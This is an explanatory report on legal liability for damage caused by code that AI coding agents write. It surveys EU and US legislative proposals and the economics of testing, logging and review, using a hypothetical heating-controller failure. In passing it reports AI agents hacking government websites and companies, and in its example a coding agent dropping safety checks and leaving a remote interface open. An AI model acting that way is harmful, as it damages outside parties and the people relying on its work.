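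Incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations revived the debate, which reached the full European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

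Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He says victims still have trouble proving fault and causation when an AI system makes autonomous decisions.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet". She argued that the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, already gives Europe a full rulebook, and that more regulation would put European developers further behind their American and Chinese competitors. Her political group is not entirely united, as Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

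The Commission has sided with those who think the existing rules are enough. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly said at a mid-October summit in Dublin that the AI Act could deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In the parliamentary debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "big reluctance" among national governments. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. No new Commission proposal was known as of early December.

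Benifei is right that the AI Act does not help someone with a flooded kitchen. But van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Product Liability Directive already treats AI systems as products, and it excludes business property for chargers and AI systems alike. Holding AI companies to the same standard as other manufacturers would therefore not improve the heating shops' position. They need a law that covers business property or makes negligence easier to prove.

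Her demand that a new law cover testing addresses a real gap. A manufacturer escapes product liability if it proves that it never released the product, either by marketing it or by bringing it into use. An AI developer whose unreleased model hacks a stranger's computer during a test could try to use that defence. That defence would not affect the heating case, where both the agent and the controllers were already on sale.

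### The American bills

Members of the US Congress have proposed at least six relevant bills and drafts. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Latest known step | Whom it would bind | Would it reach faulty code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025, referred to committee | Developers and deployers of AI systems | Yes |
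| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Developers and operators of AI agents | Probably not, it concerns hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | AI developers | Unclear |
| Trump America AI Act | Draft, March 2026 | AI developers and deployers | Possibly, if the harm was foreseeable |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced models | No |
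| Senate negotiators' draft | Under discussion, September 2026 | AI developers | Probably not |

#### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let people sue in federal court over harm from AI systems. Its sponsors, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, were mainly concerned with chatbots. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified about chatbots that had harmed their children. BillTrack50 (2025) lists the bill's referral to committee on 29 September 2025 as its last action. Durbin is leaving the Senate in January 2027, so another senator would have to reintroduce it.

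The bill's definition of an AI system extends far beyond chatbots and includes software that can make decisions for a set objective by using "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". Taken literally, this covers the heating controller, whose program compares a temperature with a target and decides whether to heat. A judge might reject that reading because it would classify almost any automatic device as an AI system.

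If the controller does count, the software maker is its developer and would be strictly liable for a defect that made the controller unreasonably dangerous. Most American states already allow such claims for burst pipes and ruined stock. The bill would add claims for "financial or reputational injury" and some emotional distress. A self-employed hairdresser who had to close her salon for a week could recover her lost income, even if nothing in the salon was damaged. A tenant whose only harm was being frightened in a cold flat might also have a claim.

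The service firm would probably still get nothing if it is a company. The bill's headings mention harm to a "business or consumer", but section 301 gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. The bill defines a "person" to include corporations, which suggests that "individual" does not include them. This may be a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by changing a word.

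If a court decided that only the coding agent is an AI system, the homeowners would have to bring their claim under the bill against the agent's vendor. The vendor couldn't object that nobody designed the agent to drop safety checks, because the bill's definition of design includes unexpected behaviours. But the homeowners would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage despite the engineer's approval. The software maker would be only the agent's "deployer", so it could ask the court to dismiss the federal claim against it if the vendor was in the case and able to pay. The homeowners' ordinary state-law claims against the software maker would continue.

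The bill could help the software maker recover money from the vendor. Section 201 makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit an AI developer's liability for harm under the bill or state law. The vendor's 60,000-euro cap might therefore be unenforceable, and the vendor would then owe its full share of the loss. The vendor would argue that the cap was reasonable because the software maker had negotiated the contract.

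The bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. AI developers could fairly object that they set their prices and bought their insurance under different rules.

#### Bills about rogue agents

Hawley announced a second bill on 29 September 2026, the day before he chaired a Senate hearing on AI agents that had hacked government websites and companies. His plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also extend criminal penalties for hacking to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that by 1 October he had introduced the bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy.

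The support is bipartisan but not broad. Most Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China. President Trump preferred a voluntary safety commitment that AI executives had just signed, which he called "morally binding". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state negligence and product liability law could already hold AI companies accountable, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also warned that hacking laws can be hard to apply because prosecutors must prove intent, a requirement written for human defendants.

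Hawley and Murphy's bill would not help anyone in either version of the heating case. The sensor fault involves no hacking. In the second version, somebody hacks the controllers, but the coding agent only left the remote interface open. A hurried approval is also more likely to be careless than reckless, since recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. If the intruder were an AI agent that a company had recklessly released, the homeowners and shops might be able to sue that company, which would be useful if the software maker had gone bankrupt.

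Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm. The homeowners are third parties because they have no contract with the agent vendor, but the vendor would argue that the controller, not the agent, caused the harm. Unless the final text expressly covers code that an agent wrote, the homeowners would face much the same dispute as they do over components in Europe.

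#### Federal override of state law

Congress can also override state law, which is called preemption. Because negligence and product liability are mostly state law, a broadly worded override could remove existing claims without creating new ones.

The Great American AI Act, which Lori Trahan drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that, in return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. They would face civil penalties for violations, but these would not compensate people whose property is damaged. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that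 many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

Senate negotiators discussed a different deal in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This duty shares only its name with the duty of care in negligence law. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. That power would let the government check developers, but would not by itself let a homeowner sue.

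Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act is more favourable to claimants. It would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. A software maker that uses a coding agent is deploying it, so the draft could cover both the software maker and the agent's vendor. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections, and it may leave much of general state law intact.

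In the heating case, an override limited to laws about AI would mainly threaten California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy. Losing the ban would matter little at first, because no defendant was known to have succeeded with that defence. An override that also covered ordinary negligence and product liability claims against AI developers would do more damage because it could end the homeowners' uncertain claim against the agent vendor. Their claim against the software maker would probably survive, because it concerns a heating controller that let a house freeze.

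## How liability and evidence rules change what developers do

The heating company already has a reason to test its updates, even without a new law, because it expects to pay for some of the damage they cause. The strength of that reason depends on how many victims claim, how much they can recover and whether the company could pay.

### Care per release and the number of releases

The standard economic model of liability treats care as something a business buys. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, uses *x* for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident and *h* for the harm. The expected cost to society is then:

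*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Under strict liability, a business pays for both care and compensation, so it spends more on care until another euro would save less than a euro in expected compensation. Suppose the software maker would have to pay the homeowners their full 2.4 million euros. As in the negligence example, a proper review costs 2,000 euros and cuts the chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.2%, which saves the maker 7,200 euros in expected compensation. If a second review at the same price would cut the chance only to 0.15%, it would save just 1,200 euros, so the maker would stop after the first.

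Negligence law can lead to the same amount of care as strict liability. The maker owes nothing if it meets the standard of care, so if courts require one proper review, the maker pays for one. But under negligence a court must work out how much care was right and how much the maker took, while under strict liability the court needs to observe only the harm.

The rules differ more in how they affect the number of updates the maker releases. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) developed this distinction between the level of care and the level of activity. Suppose a small improvement to the heating logic is worth 5,000 euros to the maker. If engineers need 4,000 euros' worth of time to write it and 2,000 to review it, the maker drops the idea. If an agent writes it for 50 euros, the total with review falls to 2,050 euros, and under negligence law the maker goes ahead. But even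 after a proper review, the update has a 0.2% chance of causing 3.3 million euros of damage. The homeowners and shops bear that expected loss of 6,600 euros. Strict liability for the homeowners' share alone would add 4,800 euros to the maker's costs, and the maker would drop the idea again.

Cheap code strengthens the case for strict liability because a business that can write changes for a few euros will find many more of them worth releasing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that AI generated about half of Google's new code by early 2026, though this figure doesn't show how many extra releases Google made.

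Releasing software less often can make it less safe, because delaying a security fix leaves devices exposed. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this risk, since a maker may also have to pay for damage caused by a missing update.

### What a review is worth to the heating company

The review saves the maker 7,200 euros only if every household claims. Many people with an 8,000-euro loss will never learn that an update caused it, or will decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. If one household in five claims, the saving falls to 1,440 euros. A maker that counts only this saving will skip the review, although it would prevent 9,900 euros of expected property damage.

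The table adds other costs one at a time.

| What the maker expects | Average saving from the review, in euros | Worth 2,000 euros to the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Every household claims | 7,200 | Yes |
| One household in five claims | 1,440 | No |
| One in five, and a one in four chance of a 500,000-euro fine after a failure | 1,815 | No |
| One in five, and 1 million euros of lost profit after a failure | 4,440 | Yes |
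| One in five, and all the shops sue in negligence | 5,940 | Yes |
| Every household claims, but the maker has only 500,000 euros and no insurance | 1,500 | No |

The fine applies more to the open remote interface than to the sensor fault, which the Cyber Resilience Act mostly does not cover. A regulator can also fine a maker before any accident, which would increase the saving.

The shops' potential claims greatly increase the maker's incentive to do a review. If the shops can prove carelessness, a maker that skips the review faces a 0.5% chance of owing them 900,000 euros, or 4,500 euros on average. A proper review that meets the standard of care removes all of that liability, even for the failures it misses.

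Reputation alone can't be relied on to make manufacturers careful, because customers choosing a thermostat can't see whether its maker tests for silent sensors. Shavell explains that perfectly informed customers would pay less for risky products, so makers would take proper care even without liability.

In theory, a court could correct for missing claimants by multiplying the damages. If only one victim in five claims, each claimant would receive five times their loss. The Directive provides for compensation, not multiplied damages, so getting more victims to claim is more realistic. In this example, the review pays for itself once 28% of households claim. A consumer association could reach that share through a representative action, and home insurers could do so by paying for the repairs and then pursuing the maker.

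### Why a developer might keep no records

Storing session logs costs little, so whether to keep them depends mainly on what they might prove. Suppose the shops have a 40% chance of proving negligence without a log, an 80% chance with a log of a careless session, and a 10% chance with a log of a careful one. Logging then reduces the maker's expected liability only if at least 57% of the sessions behind failed updates were careful, so a careless maker has reason not to keep logs.

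A maker that never created a log can usually avoid both the sanctions for lost evidence and the Directive's presumption for withheld evidence, so neither removes this advantage.

Hospitals have faced the same choice. Miller and Tucker (2012), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, found that American hospitals were one-third less likely to adopt electronic medical records after their state enacted rules that made electronic records easier to use in court. This is the best evidence that fear of litigation can discourage recording, although a medical records system is a much bigger investment than switching on a log.

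Other evidence suggests that hospitals had less to fear than they thought. *Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes* (Ransbotham, Overby and Jernigan, 2020) analysed 7,411 malpractice claims against 161 Florida hospitals. Claims took about four months (12%) less to resolve if the hospital used electronic records at the time of the alleged error. The records seemed to speed up the exchange of evidence, especially in claims that patients abandoned or that never became lawsuits. A software maker could benefit in the same way if its deployment log showed that a pipe burst before the update arrived.

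American carmakers adopted crash recorders without a legal requirement. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, dropped its 2012 proposal to make the devices compulsory because 99.6% of new light vehicles from model year 2017 already had one, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019). The comparison with coding agents is imperfect because a session log records the software maker's own conduct, while a crash recorder stores a few seconds of data, often about what the driver did, which can clear the manufacturer.

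#### When recording wins

Strict liability weakens the incentive to avoid keeping logs, because homeowners don't need to prove carelessness and a log can help the device maker recover money from the agent vendor. A long period of possible liability also weakens this incentive. In *Incident reporting systems*, a study of two hospital divisions, doctors in general medicine described the threat of lawsuits as a barrier to reporting mistakes. But a respondent in the division for births and newborns, where families can sue many years later, worried about facing a claim with no record. The Directive's ten-year limit should likewise make device makers more willing to keep logs.

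Negligence law gives makers the weakest incentive to record their sessions with AI agents, particularly if the product is unregulated and the maker expects the records to look bad. Legislators could remove the advantage of having no logs by presuming that a maker that kept none was careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) offers some support for this, arguing that strict liability serves victims better where evidence of how people and AI interacted is unavailable. The presumption would need exceptions for small makers and accidental losses, or it would punish a maker whose disk failed as harshly as one that chose not to keep logs.

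Protection from punishment is not enough to make people report problems. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 studies and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the largest group, with 161 mentions, but only 30 of these concerned litigation. Another 110 mentions concerned problems with the reporting process, including the time it took, its complexity and a lack of anonymity. Norwegian law requires hospitals to report serious events to an authority that imposes no sanctions. Yet *Adverse events reporting by obstetric units in Norway* (Johansen, Braut and colleagues, 2021) found that 12 maternity units had entered only 49 of 524 serious events in their own reporting systems.

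Automatic session logs avoid much of this problem because nobody has to fill in a form, but a log that nobody reads is unlikely to make anyone more careful. In *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*, a trial involving 840 vehicles, accidents fell by about 20% in fleets that used recorders to give drivers feedback. By contrast, *How do vehicle data recorders work*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports no proven effect on behaviour from recorders that store only crash data. A heating company would therefore gain more from discussing bad sessions with its engineers each month than from keeping the logs only for lawsuits.

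### Token approval by a person

A business tends to take the kind of care that is easy to show in court. An approval with an engineer's name on it is easy to show and costs little. If courts accepted it as proof of care, the software maker could meet the standard with a four-minute look instead of a 2,000-euro review. Vendors add to the temptation because they tell customers in their terms to check the output but cannot make them do it well.

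Agents also produce more code than people can properly review. An engineer who runs 20 sessions a day would need ten hours to review each one for half an hour. Engineers will probably just click to approve every change, which gives the company someone to blame but seldom catches defects.

A reviewer's click on "approve" does not count in a developer's favour under product liability, because that law concerns the safety of the device. It should not count under negligence law either, provided that the judge asks what the reviewer checked. Uncertainty about how a court will judge the review can also lead to unnecessary checks. Shavell notes that errors in judging care may cause businesses to take too much of it. A developer might, for example, collect a third signature on a harmless colour change.

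When a maker releases software often, automated tests are a better purchase than more sign-offs. A test bench that unplugs each sensor would cost 100 euros per release if its price were 20,000 euros and the maker used it for 200 releases. If it cut the chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 480 euros per release, even if only one household in five claimed. Engineers could then spend their time on the few changes that could let a building freeze or remove a login.

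### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often recommend placing liability on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, known as the least cost avoider. For agent-written code, that party could plausibly be the vendor, the software maker or the person who uses the finished product.

The vendor has the advantage of scale because it can spread the cost of an improvement across its customers. If it spent 1 million euros on making its agent test every failed input, and 10,000 customers benefited, the cost would be 100 euros per customer. No customer could make that improvement alone. Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that AI developers control the design, training data and safety protocols, while users usually lack the expertise to influence them.

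The software maker knows what the code is for, while the AI vendor may not know that the file controls a boiler and has no sensor to unplug to test it. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) generally favours holding the AI's developer responsible, but would hold users accountable when they understand the risks, as when a doctor relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate. A software company that lets an agent change heating controls is in much the same position as that doctor.

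The case for making the homeowner bear the loss is the weakest. She could fit a separate frost thermostat for 50 euros, but fitting one in all 30,000 homes would cost 1.5 million euros. It makes sense to hold her responsible only for easy steps she knows about, such as installing a security update after a clear warning.

The software maker could have prevented the sensor fault at the lowest cost, because a short test would have found the error. When an agent repeats a mistake across thousands of projects, the vendor is the one who can prevent it at the lowest cost. A rule that always held the same party liable would give the other too little reason to improve.

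Contracts may not solve this, even though customers should pay more for an agent that saves them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains over fees with competing businesses, which add their own safety measures. The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. For example, a provider won't add checks that cost it 1 million euros and save its customers 3 million if it can raise its fees by only 800,000.

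In Tsoy's model, minimum safety rules increase investment, though strict ones cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy mentions an earlier model, with only one downstream business and no explicit bargaining, in which weak rules reduced safety. Both results are theoretical, and Tsoy's model is about AI that runs inside a service, such as a travel agency's chatbot, so it applies only loosely to code that an agent writes once.

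A higher standard of care can also leave customers with less safe agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones could lead large AI companies to stop building specialised agents. Smaller companies with fewer resources might then supply less safe ones. A vendor could likewise refuse to offer a version tested for heating systems, leaving customers to use the general agent.

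### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a business from liability if it follows a defined process. The American government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed one for software makers, along with a law making them liable for insecure products. According to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* (2023), the process would draw on NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and change as new tools appeared. Techdirt objected that the government would in effect tell people how to write code. No such federal law was known as of early December 2026.

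Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025) lists Connecticut, Iowa, Ohio, Oregon, Tennessee and Utah as states with safe harbours for data breaches. These laws wouldn't protect a company whose software caused physical damage, such as a burst pipe. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, came closer to offering that protection. Haykel describes how private organisations would audit and certify AI developers, and how developers could then use the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage.

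The best argument for a safe harbour is certainty. A small software maker can't predict what a judge will consider reasonable in 2029, but it can follow a checklist. It would also have a reason to keep session logs, since it would need them to prove that it followed the checklist.

The main objection is that the law would reward paperwork. Suppose the required forms cost 500 euros per release and cut the chance of failure by 0.05 percentage points. The maker would choose them over the 2,000-euro review because they remove its liability entirely, even though the review prevents six times as much damage. Choi writes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that people who think NIST standards could settle what counts as reasonable care are hoping for a "quick-fix solution".

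Supporters can reply that a good safe harbour requires more than a written policy. Ohio's law requires a company to "create, maintain and comply with" its security programme (Troutman, 2021). In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey would combine a process-based safe harbour with definite minimum rules for the product, so a remote interface without a login could create liability even if the maker's paperwork was good. A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, similarly pairs immunity for listed best practices with automatic liability for listed worst ones.

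This reply works well for known security flaws but less well for the sensor fault, which might not appear on any list. It also depends on competent auditors. Haykel fears that the private certifiers under SB 813 would compete for customers by being lenient, and that progress in AI could make an audit obsolete within months.

A safe harbour also removes the cost that strict liability adds to each extra release, so makers would have less reason to limit how many releases they make. A safe harbour would be more defensible if it reduced only the damages above ordinary compensation and left the homeowners' basic claims intact. In the EU, member states could not use a safe harbour to block claims under the Product Liability Directive.

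### Developers who cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a company with few assets. A two-person company with 50,000 euros and no insurance would save at most 150 euros, on average, by buying the heating review. This matters because new companies rely heavily on agents. *AI Security Priorities* cites a statement by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that AI had generated at least 95% of the code at a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 group.

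Regulation can fill part of the gap because an authority can act before an accident. Another option is compulsory insurance, which *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends for certain AI applications. It would guarantee victims some money, but a premium that a heating company could easily afford might stop a student from selling a recipe app. Requiring insurance only for software that can injure people or damage property would mostly avoid this problem.

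Volunteer maintainers of open-source libraries could often fix an error more cheaply than anyone else, and a single repair would reach every product that uses the library. But they earn nothing from those products, so making them liable would probably cause many to stop publishing. The 2023 American strategy, quoted in the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*, and the EU Directive both avoid this by placing responsibility on commercial businesses. A software maker whose agent adds a volunteer's library therefore has a reason to test the library, and perhaps to pay the volunteer to maintain it.

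#### Insurers as overseers

Insurance can preserve or weaken a business's incentive to take care. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe care, it can charge less for careful behaviour, and the business will take the right amount of care. If the insurer can't observe it, full cover would give the business little reason to be careful, so insurers typically make the business bear part of each loss.

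An insurer that could inspect test results and session logs might charge the heating company less for reviewed releases. Weil and colleagues expect that tying premiums to safety standards and certification will encourage responsible development. But the insurer considers only the claims it expects to pay, so if one household in five files a claim, the insurer will lower the premium by about 1,440 euros for a review worth 9,900 euros to society. It also can't reward care it doesn't know how to measure, and policies that exclude AI altogether offer no discount for careful use.

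Insurers face a further difficulty because many businesses use the same few models. Weil and colleagues warn that one model's failure could affect many applications. An insurer that covers 1,000 software makers might therefore receive hundreds of claims at once, which would make it harder to price the risk or promise full cover.

### Whether liability has changed software practice

No known study has measured whether liability makes businesses test, review or record agent-written code more carefully. The economic model predicts that it will, and the hospital research shows that evidence rules can influence whether organisations adopt a technology, but neither establishes how a software company will respond.

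*Security Incentivization* (2026) is the closest experiment to a test of how liability affects developers. It offered teams of software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria bonuses, such as grade points, for improving the security of their code. The researchers found that the incentives increased security. This shows only that programmers can respond to incentives, because a bonus at the end of term is much more immediate than a lawsuit that might reach an employer years later.

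Some EU countries missed the deadline for implementing the Product Liability Directive, and their delay may offer a better test. Researchers could compare software makers that sell mainly in those countries with makers that sell mainly in countries that met the deadline. Companies that sell the same software throughout the EU would blur the comparison, because they would probably follow the strictest law everywhere.

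The missing evidence matters because liability is an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs amount to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If liability didn't make software safer, ordinary home insurance could pay for the burst pipes for less.
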